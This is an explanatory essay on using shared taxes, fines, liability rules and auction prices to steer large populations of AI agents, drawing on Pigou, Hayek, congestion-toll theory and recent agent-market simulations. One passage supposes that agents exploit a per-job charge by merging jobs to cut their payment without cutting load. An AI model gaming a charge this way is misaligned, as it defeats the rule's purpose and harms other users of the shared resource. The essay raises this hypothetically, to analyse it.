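# Steering populations of AI agents with shared taxes, penalties and liability rules

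## What does it mean to steer AI agents with a shared charge?

A shared charge is a tax, a fine, a liability rule or a price that many agents face in the same form. The charge changes what an action costs, and each agent then decides for itself whether the action is still worth taking. The AI agents here are programs that take a general instruction from a person or firm, make a plan and carry it out, buying, selling and bargaining if the plan requires it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. A charge is attractive because it would not require a regulator to follow or direct each agent, which no regulator could do for a million such programs.

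### Externalities and the charge that corrects them

The case for charging starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits of an agent's action that fall on others rather than on the agent. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare*. He compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to everybody, and argued that self-interested investors consider only their own part. For example, factory smoke dirties a town's washing, and rabbits from one landowner's game reserve spread onto the neighbour's fields. A better contract between the factory and its customers would not help the people with the dirty washing, because they are not parties to it. Pigou thought the state could help, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and to the British petrol duty, which paid for the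 roads that motor cars wore out.

Economists call a charge Pigouvian if it equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. That harm can be very different from the average harm per unit.

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. A good equilibrium is an equilibrium with the highest total benefit, counting everyone affected. Even a correctly set charge does not guarantee that agents will reach a good equilibrium. Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan observe in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) that a Pigouvian tax makes the efficient level of use an equilibrium but may also create inefficient equilibria, and that the loss in these has no upper bound.

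### Two servers

Suppose that many agents each have a job to run. An agent can send its job to a private server, which always takes 1 hour, or to a shared server, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the agents use it. A job on the shared server therefore takes 6 minutes if a tenth of the agents use it and an hour if they all do. Suppose also that there are so many agents that no single one changes x noticeably, and that each tries only to keep its own delay short.

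Without a charge, all the agents end up on the shared server. While x is below 1, the shared server is faster, so any agent still using a private server gains by switching. Switching stops only at x = 1, where every agent waits an hour and none gains by going back. Notes from Georgia Tech use the same argument to show that this is the only equilibrium.

It is a poor one. A fraction x of the agents wait x hours and the remaining 1 − x wait one hour, so the average delay is

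x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75 hours. Half the agents then wait 30 minutes, half wait an hour, and nobody waits longer than before. But without a charge this split cannot last, since every agent on a private server could halve its delay by moving.

Each agent ignores the delay that its job on the shared server adds for the other jobs there. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for this delay on roads, which multiplies the load at the best split by the rate at which delay rises with load. Here that is 1/2 × 1, or half an hour. Suppose the authority charges every job on the shared server a sum that agents value as much as half an hour of delay. Delay and charge together are then equivalent to x + 1/2 hours on the shared server, compared with 1 hour on a private one. The two are equal at x = 1/2. Agents move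 to the shared server when x is below that point and leave when it is above. The best split is now the only equilibrium, and the average delay falls from 1 hour to 0.75.

Counting the payments, no agent is better off than it was before the charge. An agent on the shared server bears half an hour of delay and a payment worth another half hour, so its total is one hour, the same as for an agent on a private server. The only gain is the revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per agent. If the authority shares it equally among all agents, regardless of which server they chose, everyone's net cost drops to 0.75 hours. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) proved in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that in every network where delays rise linearly with load, charges of this kind leave users no better off unless the money is returned to them.

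The authority could also vary the charge with the load, charging x hours' worth when the load is x. The delay and charge for using the shared server then add up to 2x, and 2x = 1 again gives an even split. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) calls this an adaptive Pigouvian policy. The authority doesn't have to work out the best split beforehand, but it does have to observe the current load, and in more complex games the population can still settle at an equilibrium that is not the best.

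The example comes from the 1920 edition of Pigou's book, which used two roads and some carts. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to prove a different point, that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition in 1924. That same year, the economist Frank Knight pointed out that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient price anyway. Knight's point also applies to the servers. An owner who charges p attracts a fraction 1 − p of the agents and earns p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, exactly the Pigouvian charge. This result depends on the private servers, which always take an hour. Without that alternative, the owner could charge far more.

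### Taxes, fines, liability and prices

The half-hour charge above is a tax, but an authority has other instruments. In theory, all four below can produce the even split between the servers.

| Signal | What triggers the payment | Who sets the amount | On the shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Each unit of an activity | An authority, beforehand | Half an hour's worth for every job |
| Fine | The breach of a rule | An authority, beforehand | A penalty for each job above half of an agent's total |
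| Liability | Harm that has occurred | Usually a court, afterwards | Compensation to the agents whose jobs took longer |
| Market price | A purchase | The agents, through their bids | An auction of slots for half of all jobs |

A tax is a posted price, which an authority sets and announces. The authority levies it on a measured quantity called the charge base, which is jobs in this case and tokens or reported income in others. Often the harm itself is hard to measure, so the charge base is a proxy that stands in for it.

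An agent owes nothing until it exceeds the limit, and then it faces the whole fine. An agent that weighs penalties against gains will exceed the limit if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. At the even split, moving one more job to the shared server saves half an hour, so if inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to be worth more than five hours to deter this.

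Liability has two main forms. Strict liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it, however careful they were. If a court could measure delay perfectly, an agent that added a job at load x would owe the others for x hours of delay, and the result would be the same as under the adaptive tax. Negligence requires whoever causes harm to pay only if they took less care than a required standard. It is closer to a fine, with the standard as the limit, except that the payment depends on the harm.

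Under the auction, the authority fixes the number of slots and lets the bidders set the price. With half the jobs on the shared server, a slot saves its holder half an hour, so competing agents bid the price up to the value of that half hour. This is a discovered price, meaning that it results from the agents' bids. The authority no longer has to know the right charge, but it must know the right number of slots.

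### Who pays when software acts

A program normally owns nothing, so the charge goes to its principal, the person or firm it acts for. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could assign liability. The first is to require every agent that enters into transactions to have a registered human or firm behind it, accountable for everything the agent does. But few legal systems make people pay for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the ordinary law of agency holds a principal responsible only for acts within the authority that the agent had or seemed to have. It is unclear how far that authority extends when the instruction was "go make $1 million". The second is to treat agents as the law treats corporations and let them appear in court under their own names. They would then need assets that a court could seize. An agent with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause would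 be judgment-proof, and a liability rule would have little effect on it.

The principal also pays the charge, while the agent chooses whether to incur it. The agents in the server example minimise delay plus charge, but an agent asked only for speed will keep using the shared server however much its principal is billed. The charge changes its behaviour only once the principal changes the instruction or the developer builds in an aversion to cost. Even then, the agent may not do what the instruction intends. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose much as the utility-maximising agents of economics textbooks would, but also later work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all. In their view, developers train agents to optimise but cannot be sure what the agents are optimising. The claim that AI agents respond to charges therefore needs testing,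 because theory alone cannot establish it.

### The hope and the worry

Steering AI agents with a shared charge means using one signal to try to bring a whole population of agents to a good equilibrium. The approach draws on Pigou's idea that a charge can make private cost match social cost. It also draws on Hayek's idea, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), that a price can coordinate people who know almost nothing about one another. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it has become more expensive, not why.

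Using the word "price" for both ideas obscures a tension between them. Hayek's prices arise from trades among people who each know their own circumstances, whereas Pigou's tax is set by an authority that must know the size of the harm. Pigou was also less confident in charges than his reputation suggests. He thought that where the relations between the people affected are very complex, as in the building of a town, government might also need direct control, for instance over the height of houses.

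*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes steering AI agents with auctions and other market mechanisms. It notes that systems of agents can make "thousands of decisions in an instant", so human oversight in real time will often be impossible and safeguards must be in place beforehand. One practical reason to hope that a charge could steer AI agents is that it can be set before they act.

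A shared charge may give every agent the same loophole and prompt them all to act at once. If the operator of the shared server charges per job, an agent can merge ten jobs into one and pay a tenth of the charge without reducing the load. Agents that all read the same price at the same time may also leave the server together.

Human taxpayers also find loopholes, share accountants and panic in crowds. But they differ from one another and take time to react, and both facts protect a tax system more than its designers may realise. Firms can make any number of copies of an AI agent, the copies react within seconds, and rival firms' agents may run on the same underlying model. Suppose a tariff contains an ambiguous line that one reader in ten gets wrong. Among a thousand independent readers, about a hundred will make the mistake, and the authority can plan for that. Among a thousand copies of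 one program, all or none could easily make it. This is a correlated response, in which agents act alike because they share a signal, a model or a method.

Hadfield and Koh connect the point to Hayek. Prices still reflect what people want if the purchasing errors of AI agents are independent and average out to zero, and if each buyer is small relative to the market. Copied agents threaten that independence. Both Hadfield and Koh and Tomašev and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading probably worsened a collapse that erased about $1 trillion in share value within 15 minutes. The crash is a precedent for programs reacting quickly to one another, but those programs were far simpler than today's agents and no tax or fine was involved, so it is weak evidence of how agents would respond to a charge. Copying can also help, because if one copy reads the tariff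 correctly, the others probably do too, and a developer who corrects a misreading in the model can correct it for every copy at once.

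## How can one price coordinate agents that know nothing of one another?

Hayek's argument starts from knowledge that no authority can collect. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone in a week. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He argued that it cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. The person on the spot therefore has to decide, but knows little about the rest of the economy and needs some way to fit their plans with everyone else's.

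Hayek used the example of tin to show how a price can coordinate people who know nothing of one another. Suppose a tin mine closes. Its buyers look elsewhere and offer more, which raises the price of tin for everybody. A can maker who has never heard of the mine finds that some uses of tin are no longer profitable and gives them up. Other firms switch to substitutes, which become more expensive too, so the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. The can maker would have done the same if a new use for tin had raised the price. Each firm sees only a small part of the economy, but these parts overlap enough for the adjustment to spread.

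Hayek claimed only that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order. He thought that real adjustments probably never match the economist's equilibrium, and that prices coordinate people less well as they become more rigid.

The same steps work on a shared server that auctions its slots. Suppose the server has three slots for the next hour and five agents want one, for jobs worth $9, $7, $5, $3 and $2 to their principals. The price rises until only three bidders remain, at $3. If one slot then fails, the price rises to $5 and the bidder with the least valuable of the three remaining jobs drops out. It doesn't know that a slot failed, or what the other jobs are worth. An administrator making the same choice directly would need to know the values of all the jobs.

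### Information and inducement

The rising price signals that slots are scarcer and gives each agent a reason to act on that information. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* traces the concerns about incentives and information to different economists. Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, had stressed that people under socialism lack incentives. Hayek added that planners would lack the necessary information even if incentives were no problem.

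A pricing scheme can fail to tell agents about a shortage or fail to give them a reason to use less, even if it succeeds at the other. If the server's operator announces that only two slots are left but charges nothing for them, every agent knows about the shortage but none has a reason to leave a slot for another. If the operator bills every principal in proportion to last year's use, slots cost money, but the bill doesn't show how scarce they are this hour.

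### Who pays to find things out?

Someone has to gather the information that a price reflects, and doing so may be expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that this limits how much a price can reveal. If the price revealed everything that informed traders knew, anyone could learn it from the price for free, and nobody would pay to become informed. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and some trader could then gain by paying for the information. Neither situation can last, so a market with fully revealing prices has no competitive equilibrium.

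Their model shows what happens instead. A risky asset returns θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so when the price is high they cannot be sure whether θ is high or the asset is merely scarce. This noise leaves some profit for the informed. Traders go on buying information until informed and uninformed do equally well, and at that point

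1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that an observer can recover from the price, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by that of ε. With ac = 0.05 and n = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the price reveals roughly 89% of the variation. For a given number of informed traders, more noise makes the price less revealing, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it. These effects cancel exactly as long as some traders but not all are informed, which is why the formula has no term for the noise. Cheaper information makes the price more revealing, which is one reason to expect agents that research cheaply to improve a market.

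How much this objection weakens Hayek's argument depends on the kind of knowledge. The shipper learns about the half-empty steamer by running ships, and a bidder for a server slot normally knows what its own job is worth, so neither has to pay separately for the information. The objection matters more when agents must spend money to learn something useful to all of them, such as whether a server is likely to fail tomorrow. An agent that only reads the price adds no information to it, and if every agent did this, the price would be uninformative.

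### When every customer has an agent

AI agents can exchange much more than a number, but a price can clear a market because it is also a commitment to trade on those terms. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* imagines a coffee grower who responds to a frost by sending buyers a note instead of a price. He writes that the harvest was poor, that his regulars come first, and that he would take less from buyers he trusts. The note contains more information than a price, but ten strangers would struggle to coordinate around ten such notes. The essay suggests that AI agents could overcome part of this difficulty, since an agent can read the whole note and sound out a hundred sellers at once.

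*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a 2026 essay by Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas on Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulation in which customers look for contractors. Each customer has six hidden weights, adding up to 1, for how much it cares about different attributes of a contractor. A match forms only if it is good enough for both sides, and its quality is the weighted sum of the contractor's attributes minus the customer's search costs. Some jobs, such as repairing a historic staircase, are harder to fit into a standard form than others, such as mounting a television.

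Krishnan and Imas compared standard forms with free text that a language model reads. They also compared letting customers do their own searching with having a platform assign matches centrally. The language model improved matches in all cases, mostly because it extracted more information from messy descriptions. Its ability to ask follow-up questions added little. Central matching did better than search when each extra action took enough of the customer's attention.

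Then they gave agents to more and more customers. When every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If contractors had kept sending the same number of replies, the extra requests would have cut the response rate only to about 10%. If the fivefold increase and the 48% rate share a baseline, contractors sent about a fifth as many replies as before. As on the crowded server, each sender ignored how its requests reduced the others' chance of getting an answer.

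Introducing money and an exchange, where agents could signal how strongly they wanted a match, recovered most of the lost welfare, partly because agents needed to send fewer messages. If 100 customers each write to all 100 contractors, they send 10,000 messages, but an exchange needs only 200, one bid or offer from each participant.

The experiment is a stylised simulation published as an essay, and the 88% depends on its assumptions about preferences and inboxes, so it is not a forecast for any real platform. The exchange also replaced much of the messaging as well as putting a price on it, so a simple charge per message might have had a smaller effect. Hayek believed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, but these agents needed somebody to build it for them. In an earlier simulation, Krishnan and Imas had found that agents did not form markets spontaneously.

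### Posted and discovered prices

The designer of a price for agents can either post it or let a market discover it from the agents' bids. Electricity grids have used both methods. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who has helped to develop electricity markets for household devices, distinguishes the two on her blog, Knowledge Problem. Under "prices to devices", an administrator calculates a price from past costs and forecasts, or takes one from an outside market, and sends it to thermostats and car chargers without any input from them. Under "prices from devices", the devices submit bids, and the market sets a price from those bids every few minutes.

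Suppose a power line can supply three heaters and five homes want heat. On a mild night they would pay at most 30, 22, 15, 9 and 4 cents for the next unit of electricity, so a posted price of 12 cents keeps exactly three heaters on. On a cold night the same homes would pay up to 40, 35, 28, 20 and 14 cents. All five amounts exceed the posted price, so every heater runs and the line overloads. If the heaters bid instead, the price rises to 20 cents without anyone having to forecast the cold. The two lowest bidders drop out, and the line can supply the other three.

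The administrator can revise a posted price, but only after someone notices the problem and works out a better figure. Posted prices can also create new demand peaks when many devices wait for the same cheap hour. A discovered price corrects itself, because excess demand raises the price and the higher price reduces demand. An authority must still set the amount for sale, as with the server slots. Engineers can work out that amount for a power line, but few regulators know how much of a harm to allow.

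### The Olympic Peninsula trial

The best-known field test of device bidding took place in Washington and Oregon from early 2006 to March 2007. *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) reports on 112 homes, split evenly among a fixed price, a time-of-day price, a real-time price and a control group. Two diesel generators, a small turbine and five municipal water pumps also took part. Homeowners picked a named comfort setting, which determined how strongly their heating and hot water responded to price, and they could override the system at any time. A market cleared every five minutes, about as often as heaters switch on and off anyway.

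The researchers treated the participants' equipment as if it were all on one power line, which it was not, and limited how much power this imaginary line could import. The market kept imports below the limit in all but one five-minute interval of the project year. The reduction in peak load depended on how tight the limit was. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate conservatively that peak load fell by 5% when the limit was 750 kilowatts and by 20% when it was 500. *GridWise Olympic Peninsula Demonstration*, a later summary by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which ran the trial, gives a sustained reduction of 15% over the year and up to 50% for periods of up to three days.

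Homes on the real-time price warmed up in the early morning, when electricity was cheapest, ahead of the expensive hours. Their thermostats could not predict anything, but the daily pattern of the price was enough to produce this shift. While the 500-kilowatt limit applied, the homes' heating and cooling used more energy than the baseline, averaging 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day compared with 12.2.

Households on real-time prices did pay less, by 27% according to Kiesling, who co-wrote the 2007 report. But the project had given each household an account of real money to cover its charges, and the household kept whatever was left at the end of the quarter. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, customers paid the lower of their usual and experimental bills. No household could lose money, so the 27% measures what participants gained, which may differ from what the electricity system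 saved.

The homes were also a small part of the load. Their price-controlled appliances amounted to about 75 kilowatts, while the generators supplied up to about 350 at peak times. For anyone designing a charge, one of the trial's most useful results is that a well-chosen premium kept the diesel generators within a fixed limit on running hours. Their environmental licences allowed only about 100 hours a year, and the researchers kept them within that limit by adding the premium to every offer from those generators.

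The trial shows that a discovered price can keep participants that know nothing of one another within a physical limit for a year. But those participants were simple devices with fixed rules, such as thermostats, which had little room to misunderstand their owners. In Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, Kiesling argues that AI agents move Hayek's knowledge problem into the relation between agent and principal rather than removing it. People often discover what they want only when they see the outcome and object to it. Until then, the agent bids based on its guess about what the principal wants, and the market price is built from such guesses.

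### Language models under market rules

Researchers have begun to run markets among language-model agents, mostly to improve the agents' work. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents that run on the same model but have different prompts bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and any reward for the result goes to the agent that earned it. Suppose a planner wins the first step with a bid of 3, and an executor wins the second with a bid of 5 and gives an answer that earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 10. The planner profits without receiving the reward itself because another agent was willing to pay to continue from where it left the task. If no agent had been willing to, the planner would have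 lost its 3.

Agents also pay a periodic rent. Those that run out of money disappear and the system replaces them with modified versions, while rich agents produce variants of themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents restricted to short outputs began at 15.9% accuracy. Its best run reached 57.0%, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the official score of 51.9% for the same model working alone without the restriction. On questions about company filings, accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, while the best rival methods reached 50%. On open-ended scientific questions, the population averaged 8.5% and the rival method 1.8%.

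The bids in this economy reflect less knowledge than Hayek's prices do. The system sets each newcomer's bid just above its highest competitor's, so that the newcomer gets at least one chance to act, and the bid never changes afterwards. Agents judge whether they are suited to a step, but not what the step is worth. The population improves mostly because agents that go bankrupt are replaced. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, acknowledges other limits. The researchers have tested only 10 to 17 agents at a time, people still write the rules, and the economy has not yet been compared with a single model given the same computing budget.

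Other agents do learn what to bid. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), publishers with separate collections of documents sell material to an agent that writes the final answer. Over time, the market came to send questions to the relevant publishers, and it succeeded in 73.4% of the last 100 rounds. Its auctions were also more accurate overall than a language model instructed to assign the work, at a similar cost. These bids convey something about value. *MarketBench* (2026) points out that this requires agents to be able to estimate their own chance of success and their own costs. An agent overconfident about a task will bid too much for it, and the resulting price will mislead the others.

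Buyers must also compare prices, and *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often do this badly. In this Microsoft simulation, agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The customers' agents had to search, ask questions and choose an offer. A customer gained the order's value minus its price, but only if the order included every dish and amenity requested. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Results were worse when the agents used an ordinary text search.

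Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' gains, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists comes partly from their own market design, and newer models may well choose better. But a business facing buyers like these can gain more by answering first than by charging less, so prices barely influence the buyers' choices even though they can see every price they ask for.

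## Does the right charge lead learning agents to the good equilibrium?

In the two-server example, a charge equal to marginal harm made the even split an equilibrium, so agents already there would stay. Learning agents usually start somewhere else. They know little about one another, and each switches whenever another action seems better for it. The charge steers them only if these individual switches together move the group towards the good equilibrium.

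### How a toll makes selfish moves raise welfare

A potential game has a single function of all the agents' behaviour, called the potential. When one agent switches its behaviour, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The agents never see the potential, but any agent that improves its own payoff also raises it, and the agents stop only when no single switch can raise it further.

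The two servers form a potential game even without a charge. When a fraction x of the agents use the shared server, an agent saves 1 − x hours by moving there. The potential is the function with this slope, x − x²/2, and it is highest at x = 1, where all the agents ended up. Welfare is the average agent's saving, x − x² hours, which has slope 1 − 2x. The adaptive tax of x hours' worth at load x reduces an agent's private gain from moving to 1 − 2x, the same as the slope of welfare. Welfare is now the potential, so every selfish move raises it until x reaches 1/2.

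The same steps give the toll for any shared resource. If f units of traffic use a link and each takes ℓ(f) hours, the total delay is f · ℓ(f). A little more traffic raises this total at the rate

ℓ(f) + f · ℓ′(f)

The newcomer already bears the first term, its own delay, so the toll is the second:

τ(f) = f · ℓ′(f)

An authority can calculate this marginal-cost toll from the traffic and delay on the link alone, as Brown and Marden point out in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019).

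Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, showed that tolls of this kind work on agents that learn. In his model, the authority managing a road network doesn't know how much any driver values the trip and sees only how many drivers use each street. He assumed very little about how drivers learn, just that routes that leave drivers better off tend to gain users, and that some drivers switch whenever any could gain by switching. If the toll on each street adjusts to its current traffic, every learning process of this kind leads to the efficient traffic pattern from any starting point. Once traffic settles, the authority can fix the tolls at their current levels, and traffic will return to the efficient pattern after a shock.

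A toll would provide a stronger guarantee if it gave each driver one best route regardless of what the others do. Sandholm explains why this can be impossible when the authority cannot tell drivers apart. If all drivers value the trip equally, the same route is best for all of them, so they all take it instead of spreading out.

*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) extends the guarantee to agents with private preferences over every action. The authority must know how the agents' actions affect one another, but it needs no information about those preferences. The result requires the total of the shared payoffs to be concave, which roughly means its graph has a single peak and no dips. Sandholm shows this holds in models of road traffic, computer networks and pollution.

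In his model of departure times, the toll has another benefit. Early and late drivers do not affect each other equally, so without tolls the game has no potential and drivers may never settle into a pattern. The toll gives the game a potential, which ensures that drivers settle into a pattern, and it also changes which pattern they reach.

The authority could instead ask all agents for their preferences, compute the best assignment and punish anyone who disobeys. Sandholm notes that the standard mechanism of this type leads to the same payments in equilibrium and does not need concavity. But it takes far more work with many agents and must be rerun when preferences change.

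Payments can replace tolls if the agents' actions benefit others. In Lahkar and Mukherjee (2019), a large population contributes to a public good, and an authority pays contributors the value of their contribution to everyone else. The efficient state becomes the only equilibrium, and agents learn to reach it. The drawback is that the authority runs a deficit, because it pays out money instead of collecting it.

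### When welfare has two peaks

On the shared server, each arrival makes the server less attractive to the next agent. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) calls such externalities self-defeating and proves that many kinds of learning then lead to equilibrium from any starting point. Some choices instead become more attractive as more agents make them, and the right charge may then fail to lead agents to the good equilibrium.

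Suppose agents choose between a clean and a dirty protocol for exchanging data. The clean one is more useful when more partners have it, so it gives each user a payoff of 3s when a share s of the agents use it. The dirty one always gives its user 1 and does 0.5 of harm to others. If everyone uses the clean protocol, each agent gets 3. If everyone uses the dirty one, each gets 1 but suffers 0.5 of harm, for a net 0.5.

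| Policy | Clean pays better once its share exceeds | Is "everyone dirty" stable? |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1/3 | Yes |
| Charge of 0.5 on dirty | 1/6 | Yes |
| Charge of 0.5 on dirty, payment of 3s to clean | 1/12 | Yes |
| Charge above 1 on dirty | 0 | No |

A charge of 0.5 exactly equals the harm, but "everyone dirty" is still stable. The first agent to switch to the clean protocol would earn nothing, while staying with the dirty one would earn it 0.5 after the charge.

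This charge is only part of the full correction, because each new clean user also benefits the existing ones. Average welfare is

W(s) = 3s² + 0.5(1 − s)

and its slope is 6s − 0.5. Paying clean users an extra 3s makes the private gain from switching equal to this slope, so welfare becomes the potential, just as Sandholm's method requires. But the slope is negative while s is below 1/12. Agents that start there climb to the nearer and much lower peak, at which everyone is dirty. Welfare is not concave here, so Sandholm's guarantee does not apply.

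Agents that sometimes choose at random will eventually leave the lower peak. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, found that under suitable prices such agents spend most of their time at the highest peak in the long run. The wait could be very long, though, because among 1,000 agents, at least 84 would have to use the clean protocol at the same time, nearly all of them against their own interest, before the others had a reason to follow.

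A temporary charge above 1 is much faster. The dirty protocol then has a negative payoff, so an agent gains by switching even if no other agent has. If a tenth of the agents, picked at random, reconsider in each round, 34% are clean after four rounds. That is more than a third, so the authority can remove the charge entirely and the rest will still switch. If it plans to keep a charge of 0.5, it can lower the charge to that level after two rounds, when 19% have switched. Nobody pays the charge once all the agents have switched.

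During the transition, early movers give up a payoff of 1 for one close to zero, and agents that wait pay the charge. Average welfare falls only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.48 at its lowest, and recovers by the time a sixth of the agents are clean. As with the servers, the authority can return the revenue to all agents in equal shares.

The authority might also overestimate the clean protocol's payoff. If that protocol yielded only 0.4 even with everyone using it, a charge above 1 would still push all the agents onto it. But they would switch back as soon as the charge fell to 0.5, and welfare would rise. Returning to the correct charge therefore tests whether the move was worthwhile, as long as the clean protocol does no hidden harm.

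### Self-fulfilling automation

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe an economy with two such peaks. Local service firms use generative AI either to support a full team or to replace part of it. Workers spend part of their wages on local services, so each firm's payroll enlarges the market for the others. A full team earns more from an additional customer, while automation needs fewer customers to break even. When a share x of firms keep full teams, a firm's gain from doing so is

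G(x) = κM(x) − dℓw(x)

Here M is the size of the local market, κ is the extra profit that a full team makes per unit of that market, d is the share of the team that automation would displace, ℓ is the size of the team and w is the wage.

Wages fall as firms automate, which makes it cheaper to rebuild a team but also shrinks the market. Banerjee and Wang assume that the second effect is stronger, so G rises with x. They prove that both extremes are then stable if G is negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1. Under further assumptions, the outcome with full teams is better for the local economy. A Pigouvian subsidy for keeping a team, or an equivalent tax on automation, may still leave the automated outcome in place, because the first firm to rebuild would lose money. The authority then needs a temporary extra incentive. If this is a tax on automation, no firm pays it once all have rebuilt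 their teams.

How long the incentive must last depends on what firms expect. Firms that look only at current profits will continue without it once x passes the point where G is zero, which is about 52% in one of the paper's numerical cases. Firms that look ahead might still automate beyond that point because they expect others to do so. If firms discount the future at the same rate at which chances to reorganise arrive, and switching is free, the safe point for ending the incentive is about 78% under the paper's formula.

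A temporary charge may also fail when firms can reorganise almost instantly. Banerjee and Wang consider forward-looking firms whose relative profits fluctuate publicly. As reorganisation gets faster, the past matters less, and in the limit firms choose whichever option would pay better if half of the others chose it. If that option is automation, a temporary tax has no lasting effect. This is relevant to AI agents, which can change course much faster than firms. The clean protocol is the better option by this measure, since it yields 1.5 when half the agents use it and the dirty one yields 1.

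Having two stable outcomes is also rare in the paper's illustrative figures. In the central case with a fixed wage, it happens only if automation displaces between 35.9% and 39.2% of a team, and flexible wages narrow that range further. Firms below the range keep their teams without an added incentive. Above it, automation is more profitable even in the largest market, so if full teams are still better for the economy, the incentive to keep them has to be permanent.

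### Extra equilibria from differences between agents

Crowding can also produce more than one equilibrium under a marginal-cost toll if agents differ. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* gives an example with two roads, each with a delay equal to its load. Half of the drivers value an hour at 0.5 and the other half at 1.5. In the best arrangement, one road carries 7/12 of the traffic, made up of all the drivers who value an hour at 0.5 and a few of the others. The remaining drivers take the emptier road.

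If each group splits evenly between the roads, the roads are equally full and equally harmful to join, so their tolls are equal and no driver has a reason to move. The total cost of time is 0.5, about 4% above the minimum of 0.479. This even split is unstable, because most small disturbances would push the drivers towards one of the best arrangements. The "everyone dirty" outcome is further from the best outcome and harder to escape.

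The paper proposes a toll that needs less information. The authority observes only the total traffic on each road and charges as if the mix of drivers there were already the best one. In the example, it assumes that an hour is worth an average of about 0.64 to drivers on the busier road and 1.5 to those on the emptier one. This breaks the tie at the even split. The toll is usually wrong until the drivers reach the target, when it becomes correct.

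The proof that learning agents reach the good equilibrium covers only two groups on two separate roads. It also assumes replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning in which a choice spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the average. The authority must know each group's size and how much the group values time. The result comes from an unfinished working paper, so it is best treated as a promising special case.

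### When agents weigh money differently

In the road example, the drivers valued time differently and the authority knew by how much. An authority that charges many AI agents the same toll often won't know how much each one cares about money. An agent told to finish quickly at any price ignores the toll, while one on a tight budget goes far out of its way to avoid it.

Brown and Marden show that a marginal-cost toll can then increase congestion. Their example has two units of traffic and two links, A and B, each with a delay equal to its load. One unit ignores tolls, and the other weighs a toll the same as an equal amount of delay.

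| Route | Delay (hours) | Traffic without tolls | Traffic with tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link A, then a fixed hour | Load on A + 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fixed hour, then link B | 1 + load on B | 1 | 0 |
| Link A, then link B | Load on A + load on B | 0 | 1 (ignores tolls) |
| Bypass | 3 | 0 | 1 (minds tolls) |

Without tolls, the traffic splits between the first two routes and every trip takes 2 hours, for a total of 4, which is the best possible result. A toll on each link equal to its load drives the traffic that minds tolls onto the bypass, which takes 3 hours. The traffic that ignores tolls then uses the freed space to take both links in a row, with a delay of 2 hours, so the total rises to 5.

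Their main theorem applies when the authority does not know how users weigh money and some users may hardly care about it. It shows that if a rule sets the toll on each link from that link's own delay function, and improves the worst-case ratio of the delay under selfish routing to the lowest possible delay, then it must make congestion worse on some network with some population.

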